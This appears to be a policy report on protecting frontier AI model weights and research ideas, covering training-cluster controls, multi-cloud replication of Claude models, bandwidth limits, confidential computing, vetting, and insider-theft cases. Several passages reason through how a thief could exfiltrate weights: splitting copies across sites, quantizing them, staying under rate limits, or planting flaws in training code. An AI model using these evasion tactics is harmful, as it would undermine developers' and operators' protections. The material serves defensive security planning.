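Hardware faults can also hide sabotage. Numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting a fault, interrupted the same Meta job 37 times. Engineers took between several hours and several days per investigation to trace these interruptions to seven servers. In one case, 32 adjacent parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. A saboteur who altered a few parameters could produce similar symptoms, and engineers would reasonably suspect a bad chip first.

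Security teams disconnect infected office laptops, but disconnecting one server from a conventional training job stops every accelerator in the job. Recovery takes up to ten minutes at 100,000 accelerators. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a ten-minute stall wastes about $33,000, a loss operators can bear and already do whenever hardware fails. Meta's newer system reduces the stall to about three minutes by letting unaffected groups of accelerators continue. But the groups keep exchanging gradients, so isolating one doesn't undo tampering that has already spread to the rest.

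The cost rises steeply when nobody knows how far the intruder got. Shutting the same cluster down for a week to check its firmware would waste nearly $34 million at the assumed price. The operator would then need a checkpoint from before the intrusion, but the 512-accelerator design keeps only the latest three, which go back half an hour at most. Those are enough to recover from a failed chip, but not from an intruder who began altering the model two weeks earlier. Frontier developers probably keep some older checkpoints, which means they have more copies to guard.

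FAI recommends written plans for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning. Government guidance on such incidents is at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin that uses "SI" to mean "super intelligence", lists an update to the agency's general incident response guide as future work.

### Three controls in a training cluster

Boundary protection, SC-7 in the SP 800-53 catalog, requires an organization to monitor and control communications at a system's external connections and at key internal ones. The external requirement applies almost unchanged at the cluster's edge, and may be easier to meet there than at the benefits agency. A cluster used only for training has no public customers, so its operator can block nearly all outside traffic by default and allow only a few routes for data, software and administrators. The internal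 requirement works on the management and storage networks. In the fabric, the operator can divide machines into groups that can't connect to one another, but an assessor who expects a device to inspect the traffic between them will have to accept those divisions as a substitute.

System monitoring (SI-4), which requires an organization to detect attacks and unauthorized connections, needs more adaptation. Conventional tools can still do this on login servers, storage systems and management machines. Meta's fault-finding tool could be a model for monitoring the fabric. It collects records every 5 to 20 seconds from the software that coordinates communication among the accelerators, without slowing training. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

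The result is good evidence that operators can observe a fabric continuously without reading everything that crosses it. But the tool looks for machines that stall or run slowly, so it would miss a thief who copies memory without disturbing the job. An intruder who controls a server might also falsify its records. A developer could probably use the tool's data to flag unexpected connections, but would need to test the method against people trying to avoid detection.

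Protection of data in transit (SC-8) is the control that fits training clusters worst. The moderate and high baselines call for encryption, which works normally on the management network and on most links to the outside. Encryption is particularly important where a fabric leaves the building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a Meta network that joins accelerators in several nearby buildings, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic between separate data centers. Inside the hall, software encryption would send data through the main processor, which RDMA was designed to bypass. Some newer network cards can encrypt in hardware, but where the fabric doesn't support this, the cluster can't meet the default requirement. The authorizing official can accept locked halls and guarded cables instead. These are a reasonable substitute for protecting against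 wiretapping, and encryption wouldn't stop an attacker who had compromised a server, since the server holds the keys.

FAI calls many of the existing controls "foundational" and recommends adapting the high baseline through an overlay. NIST also treats the existing controls as a foundation, and Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on its *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), which adapts SP 800-53 for supercomputers. The three controls above support adapting the existing controls, because their aims still make sense in a cluster even where the usual method of meeting them doesn't work.

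Controls for the fabric remain the least settled. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, which requires every user, device and workflow to prove its identity continuously and have permission for what it does. Their draft doesn't explain how to apply this to network cards that write directly into one another's memory. Checking every request there could add the delay that engineers built the fabric to remove.

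## Weights copied to many data centers for public use

During training, most copies of a model's weights are kept in one place. To sell access to the finished model, the developer has to load the weights onto many machines that handle requests from the public, often in buildings that other companies own. Government rules for protecting secrets favor keeping few copies, on machines the public cannot reach and in buildings the holder controls.

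US rules tell agencies to reproduce classified material as little as the work allows and to keep it in approved safes or rooms. For the most sensitive material, a named custodian often has to account for each copy. If a copy goes missing, investigators have a short list of rooms to search and people to question. The rules don't forbid copying, and governments run classified networks that reach many sites. But those sites need approval to hold classified material, the users have clearances, and the public can't send requests to the networks.

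A popular AI model needs many copies mainly because one machine can serve only a limited number of people at once. An eight-accelerator server with 192 gigabytes of memory per chip has room for a one-terabyte model, so a site with 500 such servers could hold 500 running copies. Spreading the copies over several sites keeps the service available if one site fails. Some customers have to keep their data within a country or region, so the model has to run there. Placing copies near users also reduces delay, but this matters less for long answers, which take much more time to generate than to send across an ocean.

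### Where Claude Opus 5 runs

Anthropic offers Claude Opus 5 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the most detail. It groups its data centers into geographic Regions and runs the model through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists 19 commercial Regions in 13 countries that can process requests: four in the United States, two in Canada, eight in Europe, two each in Australia and India, and one in South Korea. AWS also offers the model in GovCloud, its separate Regions for US government work.

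Customers in 33 Regions, including Cape Town and Bahrain, can choose global routing, which may send a request anywhere in the world. The list of Regions shows only where a request can start, so it doesn't prove that the weights are there.

Google also runs Claude on its own clusters. In *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*, Larbi and Nardini (2026) explain that global routing can redirect traffic to Belgium when a US location runs short of capacity. Google Cloud warns customers that it may process globally routed requests in any of its locations. Microsoft's arrangement differs because Anthropic operates the service that customers reach through Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose between machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's own infrastructure.

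| Route to Claude Opus 5 | Who runs the service | Whose infrastructure | Where requests may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | 19 named commercial Regions, GovCloud, or anywhere under global routing |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google | A chosen region or jurisdiction, or anywhere under global routing |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft | The United States only, or global |
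| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Global |

The companies publish these locations to tell customers where their data goes. A single Region normally contains several data centers, and the companies don't publish which buildings hold the weights or how many copies exist.

If the benefits agency ran its letter tool on Opus 5 in GovCloud, a thief who wanted the weights could attack the least protected commercial copy instead.

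### From the training cluster to accelerator memory

No company publishes the whole route its weights take. AWS describes parts of it, and Guo and Tomlinson describe the usual layout of an AI data center, so most of the remaining steps are easy to infer.

Engineers choose a checkpoint, test and adjust the model, and save the release version, probably in object storage. Object storage handles huge files cheaply and has two basic operations, storing a file and retrieving it. Anyone who steals a credential with permission to retrieve the weights can therefore copy the whole model without breaking into an accelerator.

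For Bedrock, the developer then delivers the model to AWS by uploading it to an escrow account, according to documentation quoted in a 2024 answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS deploys each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer can't enter. A user on AWS Community writes that the base model is kept in Amazon's object storage in a separate account. The serving software loads the weights from storage into the fast memory attached to each accelerator.

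| Stage | Where the weights are | Who could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Accelerator memory, local drives and checkpoint storage | Researchers and engineers with access to the job, cluster administrators, anyone who controls the management plane |
| Release | The developer's object storage | Release engineers, storage administrators, anyone holding a suitable credential |
| Delivery | The cloud company's receiving account | The developer's release staff and the cloud company's storage administrators |
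| Regional storage | Copies near the serving machines | The cloud company's deployment software and the people who maintain it |
| Serving | Accelerator memory | The serving software, the machine's administrators, an intruder who breaks out of another customer's workload |

The table omits customers because they receive only answers. Most of the developer's staff don't need to read the weights either. RAND noted that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to the full file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that runs the model without releasing a copy. Weights are easier to protect this way in storage than during serving, when ordinary accelerators need them unencrypted in memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator doesn't clear that memory properly after a task, the next customer on a shared chip may be able to read what is left.

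### What owner, operator and customer want from one another

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among the model's owner, the data center's operator and the customer. The owner wants to keep its weights from the operator, and the customer wants to keep its prompts from both companies. The operator has to run the owner's software and the customer's requests without letting either compromise its machines.

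Protecting one party often means giving up something another wants. Under the Bedrock arrangement, the developer can't enter the account that holds its own model. This helps keep customers' prompts away from the developer, but the developer has to rely on AWS to guard the weights. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) promises "zero operator data access", meaning that neither company's operators can see prompts or responses, but the promise doesn't mention the weights.

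Anthropic is in charge of the service on Foundry, so it keeps more control, but customers have to trust it with their data. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, bars the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry because Anthropic processes the data. This is one Reddit comment and is little evidence of how common such refusals are, but the objection makes sense for a regulated bank.

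Misuse monitoring worsens the conflict. When Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Opus, came to Bedrock, AWS told customers that they had to allow data retention and that their data would then leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic wanted the records because some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers of that later model must instead opt in to review by AWS. Under both arrangements, customers who want the strongest model must let another company keep their prompts.

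Larbi and Nardini advertise FedRAMP High compliance for Claude on Google Cloud. Like the benefits agency's ATO, this compliance is about protecting the government's data, so it gives Anthropic little assurance that Google's administrators can't copy Claude.

### Training across several sites

The number of copies can also grow before release. Guo and Tomlinson explain that developers spread training over several data centers when one site can't supply enough power, cooling or space. They cite Microsoft, which links distant sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables. An attacker could intercept traffic on these links or pose as one site to the other.

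The bigger difficulty is the speed of the link. Take the two-trillion-parameter model from Meta's training work, with its 20-second rounds. If two sites each held a full copy and exchanged every correction in each round, at two bytes per parameter, each would send

4 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 20 seconds = 1.6 terabits a second.

The weights are the same size as the corrections exchanged during training, so a thief could send a complete copy over the same link in 20 seconds. Limiting the link to 10 megabits a second would make the theft take 37 days, but each training exchange would take just as long. Engineers can exchange corrections less often or compress them, but they would have to cut the traffic about 160,000-fold to fit within that limit.

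*Security Architecture Overview*, part of a proposed standard for RAND's SL5, would confine each protected weight enclave to one facility and limit its outbound bandwidth. It says the limit may make training across sites infeasible, and speculatively suggests carrying training updates between buildings once a day on encrypted drives.

### Thirty sites and a shared flaw

Suppose a model runs at 30 sites, and each has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that exposes the weights. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is

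1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

An auditor could inspect any one of these data centers and reasonably judge the risk of theft there to be small. But a thief needs only one copy, and the chance that the weights are stolen from at least one site is still about one in four.

The sites aren't really independent, because they probably run the same serving software and depend on the same login system. Correlation alone doesn't make a first theft more likely. If each site's 1% came entirely from one shared flaw, the chance of losing the model would be 1%, and the thief would get into all 30 sites at once. In practice, a shared flaw adds to the local risks. With a 5% yearly chance of a compromise through shared software, on top of the local 1% at each site, the total becomes

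1 − (0.95 × 0.99³⁰) ≈ 30%.

Shared software also attracts attackers, who can justify spending much more on a flaw that gives them access to every site. But the developer can fix that flaw everywhere with one patch.

Anthropic says it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's accelerators (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). An attack that exploits a driver flaw in one chip family probably wouldn't work on the others. But the company has to secure three sets of low-level software, and a thief can attack whichever is easiest to break into.

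### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

Operators can use rate-limited gateways, like those suggested for training clusters, to slow theft from the machines that serve a model. For a one-terabyte model, or 8 trillion bits, copying takes

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit a second

8 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits a second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, at 10 megabits a second.

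An intruder could finish a 2.2-hour copy overnight, while a copy that takes nine days gives a security team a realistic chance to notice if someone is watching the traffic.

A public service could work under such a tight limit because text is very small compared with weights. A token is roughly four bytes, so 10 megabits a second can carry about 300,000 tokens of plain text a second. Encryption and message formatting would reduce that number considerably, and a busy site would need a higher limit, though probably still far below 1 gigabit a second. The limit would have to apply only to the machines that hold the weights, because the rest of a cloud data center sends out huge amounts of data for other customers.

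The thief can also cut the copying time from nine days to 2.3 by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Replication weakens the limit further, because an intruder who can exploit the same flaw at all 30 sites could take a different thirtieth of the file from each. At 10 megabits a second per site, copying the full 16-bit file would take 7.4 hours. Operators would have to compare traffic across sites to detect this, and for a model on three clouds that would require three competing companies to share security records.

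A patient thief could instead stay well under the limit. Sending the full file at 1 megabit a second, hidden among ordinary answers, would take about three months. Opus 5 will probably still be on sale then, since AWS has promised to keep it available until at least July 2027.

A bandwidth limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also needs an exception for the developer, who has to send each new model to every site. At 10 megabits per second, one delivery would take more than nine days, so the developer would need either a faster channel or encrypted drives, and an attacker would try to use the same channel.

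### Encrypting the weights while they run

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the machine has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing extends the protection to data in use by processing it inside a sealed area of the hardware. The developer sends the weights encrypted and keeps the key. The chip produces a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. The developer's key server releases the key only if the report matches the expected values. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, where the operating system and the operator's administrators aren't supposed to be able to read them.

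This addresses the trust problem most directly, because it lets a developer use another company's data center without trusting everyone who works there. It could also protect customers' prompts, though any misuse monitoring would then have to run inside the sealed area too.

Current chips don't fully protect model weights in a data center that someone else owns. *Security Architecture Overview* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected part of the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so a flaw in that processor can expose the accelerator. It also reports that commercial chipmakers don't try to defend against physical attacks. This is a serious gap in such a data center, because the operator's technicians can touch the hardware.

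Approved software can also leak weights. An attacker may be able to combine several permitted operations to send out data that none of them would send alone, and the proposed standard identifies no mechanism in current chips that prevents this. The developer's key server and software approval process also become valuable targets, because one malicious approval could release the key at all 30 sites. Confidential computing therefore works better with a bandwidth limit than as a replacement for one.

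### Keeping the most sensitive models in fewer places

Using fewer sites is the simplest measure, and it resembles the government's approach to classified documents. In the example, cutting the number of sites from 30 to six lowers the independent risk from 26% to about 6%. The 5% risk from a flaw in the shared software stays the same, so the combined risk falls only from 30% to about 11%, almost half of which comes from that flaw.

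Anthropic and its partners already restrict some of their more capable models. AWS offered Claude Mythos Preview, which is strong at finding software flaws, in only one Region, in Virginia, and only to an approved list of organizations (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). In Foundry, only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure machines, while Fable and Mythos run on Anthropic's infrastructure. AWS lists six commercial processing Regions for Fable 5.1, all in the United States and Canada, compared with 19 for Opus 5.

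These restrictions may have as much to do with limited capacity or misuse as with theft. AWS also offers global routing for Fable 5.1 without naming the destinations, so the restriction on that model is less strict than it looks. A European customer who needs processing to stay in Europe can't get that guarantee on Bedrock, so the developer loses some business by limiting where the model runs. This creates pressure to add sites as a model becomes popular.

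Restricting where the weights are stored also doesn't restrict who can use them. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had no way to check nationality, so the ban effectively applied to everyone. Keeping every copy in Virginia wouldn't have solved that problem, though it would keep the weights out of reach of foreign courts and police, who can order data centers in their own countries to hand over equipment.

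### Copying a model through its answers

None of these measures stops an attacker from imitating the model. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. A billion tokens of answers is about 4 gigabytes of text, 250 times smaller than the one-terabyte weights file. At 10 megabits a second, sending it would take under an hour, and the traffic would look like ordinary service because every answer went to a paying customer.

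Distillation usually produces a weaker model that is good at whatever the attacker's questions covered, and the attacker still has to pay to train it. The original weights are therefore still worth stealing, but distillation limits what guarding them can achieve.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and answers and screening prompts for signs of distillation. An attacker can respond by spreading queries over many accounts and several clouds, so that no operator sees enough to become suspicious. Anthropic applies the extra policies for its most capable models on other companies' platforms as well as its own, which should help. But detecting a slow campaign still requires someone to keep and compare customers' prompts, and many customers choose a cloud service because it promises not to.

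## Personnel vetting, need-to-know and open research

Bandwidth limits and encrypted chips protect a file, but they can't stop a researcher from describing the technique behind it to someone else. Governments have the same problem with their secrets, and they deal with it partly by controlling who learns them.

### How classified work controls people

Suppose the company behind the benefits agency's letter tool wins a second contract, to adapt its model for an intelligence agency, and wants to assign an engineer to it. The engineer normally has to be a US citizen. Naturalized citizens qualify, but a foreign national can get at most limited access, up to the Secret level, and only in rare cases where the government urgently needs that person's skills. The engineer also can't apply alone, because a government contract has to require the access and the company needs its own approval to do classified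 work.

The engineer fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the engineer, and then an adjudicator decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work for contractors. Once the clearance is granted, automated record checks continue for as long as the engineer holds it.

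A clearance makes an engineer eligible to see classified information but doesn't entitle them to any particular piece of it. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds the information must also decide that the engineer's task requires it. The most sensitive programs divide their material into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. An engineer must read compartmented intelligence in an accredited room, without a phone, and sign an agreement to submit related writing for government review before publishing it, even after leaving the job.

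All this applies to classified information. A developer's weights and training methods are normally just trade secrets, so the company can't obtain clearances for its staff just to protect its own work. Mitch and colleagues suggested giving AI developers more access to government vetting programs, and one proposed SL5 standard includes a private vetting scheme.

### Eight months for a Top Secret clearance

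ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, puts the current wait for a contractor's employee at 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. For an engineer who applied for Top Secret clearance on the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, a 243-day wait would have ended the day after the launch of Opus 5, four versions later.

Other official figures are much shorter, mainly because they measure different things.

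| What the figure measures | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors, investigation only | 97 days | 59 days |
| Contractors, adjudication only | 126 days | 117 days |
| Whole government, whole process, early fiscal 2026 | 205 days | 92 days |
| DCSA investigations only, fastest 90% of cases, April to June 2026 | 60 days | 40 days |

The last row comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which tracks vetting across the government and groups Top Secret cases with other high-risk positions. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that the council's government-wide totals include a very large number of military recruits, which probably explains much of the gap. An AI developer should expect something closer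 to the contractor figures.

None of these numbers is very reliable. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, notes that the council first reported 104 days for Secret clearances and later published 92 for the same quarter without mentioning the change. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, cites a GAO review from December 2025 that found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate. The official goals are 75 days for high-risk positions and 40 for moderate-risk ones, so the government is missing its targets according to any of the whole-process figures.

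Investigation capacity is probably not the main obstacle for AI companies. DCSA had more than 152,000 investigations pending in the quarter that ended in June 2026, up from 98,000 in January. A developer that submitted 5,000 employees at once would add about 3% to that backlog, and the government could prioritize them.

Shortening each case is harder. DCSA hopes automation will help, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but the investigation takes only 97 of the contractor's 243 days, so even an instant one would leave a wait of nearly five months. Agencies can let people start work on a preliminary decision, and the council estimates that about 80% of workers do, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Agencies usually want a final decision before granting access to compartmented material. The US government's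 own cyber defense agency had about 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance in September, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Foreign researchers, shared code and job changes

A citizenship rule would probably do the most damage at an AI developer. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, looked at where researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had studied. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China, 37% in the United States and the rest elsewhere. The sample is four years old and includes university researchers, and frontier developers publish too little for it to represent their staff well. It also records where people studied, not their citizenship, and some of the foreign graduates have since become Americans.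 The data therefore can't show how many researchers a citizenship rule would exclude, but the number is likely to be large.

Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force working toward SL5, argued in the talk *Security* that developers have no time to move to an all-citizen staff. Thiergart said that noncitizens hold an extremely high share of technical jobs, perhaps including critical ones that nobody else could fill. The talk's figures for particular companies are informal guesses, but the objection comes from someone who wants much stronger security than developers have now.

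Need-to-know conflicts with how research teams share information. An engineer investigating a training failure may have to read old chat messages, experiment logs and another team's code. A strict need-to-know rule would require someone to approve access to each. AI coding assistants make the rule harder to enforce, because an assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal restricted material to an employee who can't open the original file.

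Developers build on open-source packages that change every few weeks, and their engineers often send fixes back. Updates to these packages can carry an attack, and the fixes engineers submit can reveal what the company is building. A developer can freeze package versions and inspect updates in a separate environment, but it then runs older software. Checking outgoing fixes is more like the government's prepublication review, and burdens engineers who submit small fixes every week.

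Publishing research attracts talented people and lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also reveals methods. Companies already hold some papers back. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. A company can lift such an embargo whenever it likes, but former intelligence employees remain subject to prepublication review for life.

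People with security clearances also change employers, and within the Department of War a transfer takes about two days, so frequent job changes are less of a conflict than they may seem. But a contractor's cleared employees usually keep working for the same government after they move, and that government still controls the information. An AI researcher who joins a competitor takes what they know with them. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival, so the old employer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law.

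### Why ideas are harder to confine than weights

At the 10-megabit-per-second limit, a one-terabyte model would take nine days to transfer, but a three-kilobyte page of notes would take about two thousandths of a second. Researchers also need to know the ideas to do their work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider how complex an idea is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. They find no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

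Their study rests on the judgment of 20 specialists, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The specialists were most worried about human sources, including employees who reveal too much in casual conversation. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The study lists 44 methods of attack, including six added specifically for ideas, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

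A stolen training method can be worth more than a stolen model to a state with chips, data and skilled engineers, because the state can use the method in every model it trains afterward. It may not be worth more to a thief who lacks those resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the technique before its publication could have used it to make each model they trained afterward more useful.

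The study sets out five levels of protection for ideas, matched to the same attackers as SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the ones below it and assumes the developer already protects its weights to the same level.

| Level | New protection for information | New rules for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private test versions of models, monitoring software on key computers | Almost none |
| 2 | Encrypted devices, informal need-to-know within teams | Security training, exit procedures for leavers |
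| 3 | Formal sensitivity labels, named compartments, limits on copying and screen capture | Screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behavior, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, networks cut off from the outside, no externally hosted coding assistants | Publication review, travel limits, reporting of relationships, remote work only from approved places |
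| 5 | Physically isolated facilities, separate suppliers for different compartments | Clearances or equivalent vetting, no remote work on protected ideas, no one in more than one top compartment, living quarters on site |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and level 3 resembles the practice of a careful company. Level 4 begins to govern employees' lives outside work and is the first to include publication review, which every holder of compartmented intelligence accepts. The study doesn't recommend a level, because the choice depends on a developer's ideas and who might want them.

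### The Google and OpenAI cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded the pages to a personal cloud account. In the same period, Ding secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded another company in China. The Justice Department announced the charges in March 2024. According to the indictment, Ding got around Google's monitoring by pasting text into a notes program on a work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those.

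In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge threw out part of that verdict on August 20. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of espionage because an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft didn't prove that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

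Ding took two thousand pages in a year, or about eight per working day, so an alarm triggered only by large transfers could easily have missed the theft. A background check at hiring probably wouldn't have helped, because Ding's dealings with Chinese companies came later. Need-to-know rules might have limited the loss, but Ding's job required access to some of the material. Google's best chance was probably to restrict uploads to personal accounts. That would stop a careless thief, but someone more careful could still photograph the screen.

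The second case involves an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who joined the company in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room regularly hosted discussions of proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the engineer was not authorized to enter the room. According to the complaint, the engineer had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars.

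The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9. The engineer is charged with a single count of intercepting private conversations, but not with espionage, and has pleaded not guilty. The trial is set for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

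If the allegations are true, the recorder was meant to capture information that securing model weights does not protect. OpenAI had restricted access to the room, but it had no camera there when someone planted the device. Government facilities for the most sensitive work ban personal electronics and inspect rooms for hidden devices, and either measure might have helped.

A citizenship rule would have kept both engineers out of classified work, along with thousands of honest colleagues. Two cases can't show that foreign nationals are more likely to steal, and citizens with clearances have leaked secrets too. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. He maintained computer systems and didn't need to read the intelligence on them, so enforcing need-to-know would probably have helped more than a stricter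 background check.

### What compartments cost

The case against compartments is that researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartments typical of secret government programs would reduce productivity too much to be workable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider the ban on working across top compartments particularly hard for AI research. Meta took a long time to find the servers causing its silent errors, and would have taken even longer if the people who understood the chips couldn't look at the model.

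Secrecy can also hide dangerous mistakes. Richard Feynman, who worked on the first atomic bombs, recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge plant stored uranium unsafely because nobody had told them what it was for. The plant became safer once scientists explained the danger. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on much freer discussion among the scientists. This openness helped them solve problems quickly, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, learn the bomb design that he gave to the Soviet Union.

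Researchers who can't publish, travel freely or discuss their work may leave for a competitor. This seems likely at level 5, where staff might have to live on site, and much less likely at level 2. No one has measured the effect, and the cost of lost productivity is also hard to estimate.

Developers have nevertheless found some compartments worthwhile. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted information about its o1 model to approved staff while the model was in development, and that staff had to check that a colleague was on the list before discussing it in shared offices. This resembles need-to-know without the government's clearances or special buildings. Since companies already have commercial reasons to restrict a few projects, the practical question seems to be how many to restrict.

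The specialists in the RAND study generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed mostly about whether the benefits justify the costs. Company-wide rules are therefore hard to defend. A training method that only five people need and that may stay useful for years is a good candidate for a compartment, but a small improvement that hundreds of engineers use and competitors will probably discover within months is not.

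### Strict access to weights, freer discussion of research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a possible compromise in which a developer protects weights at level 4 but ideas only at level 2. Weights would stay on isolated servers that a small, carefully vetted group could administer. Other researchers would run experiments through controlled tools and discuss methods fairly freely within the company.

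Restricting thorough vetting to employees who need direct access to the model weights avoids much of the conflict over staffing. If 200 of a developer's 5,000 employees needed that access, the company would have to vet only those 200 thoroughly, and could start months before they needed it. Foreign researchers could keep contributing to most projects. Securing the weights also protects some ideas indirectly, since stolen weights can reveal parts of a model's design.

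But level 2 is meant to stop opportunistic outsiders, and protection against insiders begins at level 3. Ding took documents, so tighter control of weights would not have stopped him. Nor would this arrangement stop someone from placing a recorder in a conference room, or a foreign intelligence officer from befriending a researcher at a conference. It would also give the developer little protection against a rival state with plenty of chips, which may want the training methods more than any one model.

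Researchers who can't read the weights may still be able to damage or steal them. Someone who writes training code can insert a flaw that changes the finished model, and code that runs beside the weights might copy them out. Thiergart warned that stolen technical secrets can also help outsiders plan better sabotage. A second engineer can review changes before they run, and the servers can block unexpected connections, but both measures also restrict ordinary research.

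A developer could close part of the gap by giving a few projects level 3 protection and leaving the rest open. It would then have to decide early which ideas to protect, often before anyone knows whether they work. By the time an experiment has clearly succeeded, the people who discussed it freely already know the method, and some of them may have changed jobs.

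## What the Office of Personnel Management breach shows

Vetting people for access to secrets creates a detailed file on each of them, and those files are worth stealing too. In 2014 and early 2015, intruders copied background records on about 21.5 million people, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM is the US government's human resources agency, and it then ran most background investigations. It had broken many of the security rules, although people sometimes cite it as an agency that lost its data despite complying with them. It had also left serious weaknesses unfixed after its own authorization process found them.

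### Two intruders in one network

Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee investigated the breach for a year and published their findings in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). They traced the first known access to July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM kept such poor records of network activity that nobody will ever know everything the intruders took, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

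In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team told OPM that someone was taking data from its network, according to GCN (2016), a government technology magazine. OPM watched the intruder, whom investigators called X1, while planning one large clean-up. OPM went ahead with the clean-up in late May, after X1 began loading software that records keystrokes onto database administrators' workstations (Krebs on Security, 2016).

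The clean-up missed a second intruder, X2, who had logged in on May 7, 2014, with credentials stolen from an OPM contractor. According to SecurityWeek, background investigation files were then stolen in July and August 2014, personnel records in December, and fingerprints in early 2015. The investigators thought X2 may have used system manuals that X1 had taken earlier. OPM noticed the first sign of X2 on April 15, 2015, 343 days after the break-in.

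OPM had meanwhile believed the danger was over. The House Oversight Committee's *OPM* (2016), the transcript of a June 2015 hearing, quotes a July 2014 statement by OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta. She credited her chief information officer, Donna Seymour, with making sure the earlier breach exposed no personal information. X2 started copying the background files that same month.

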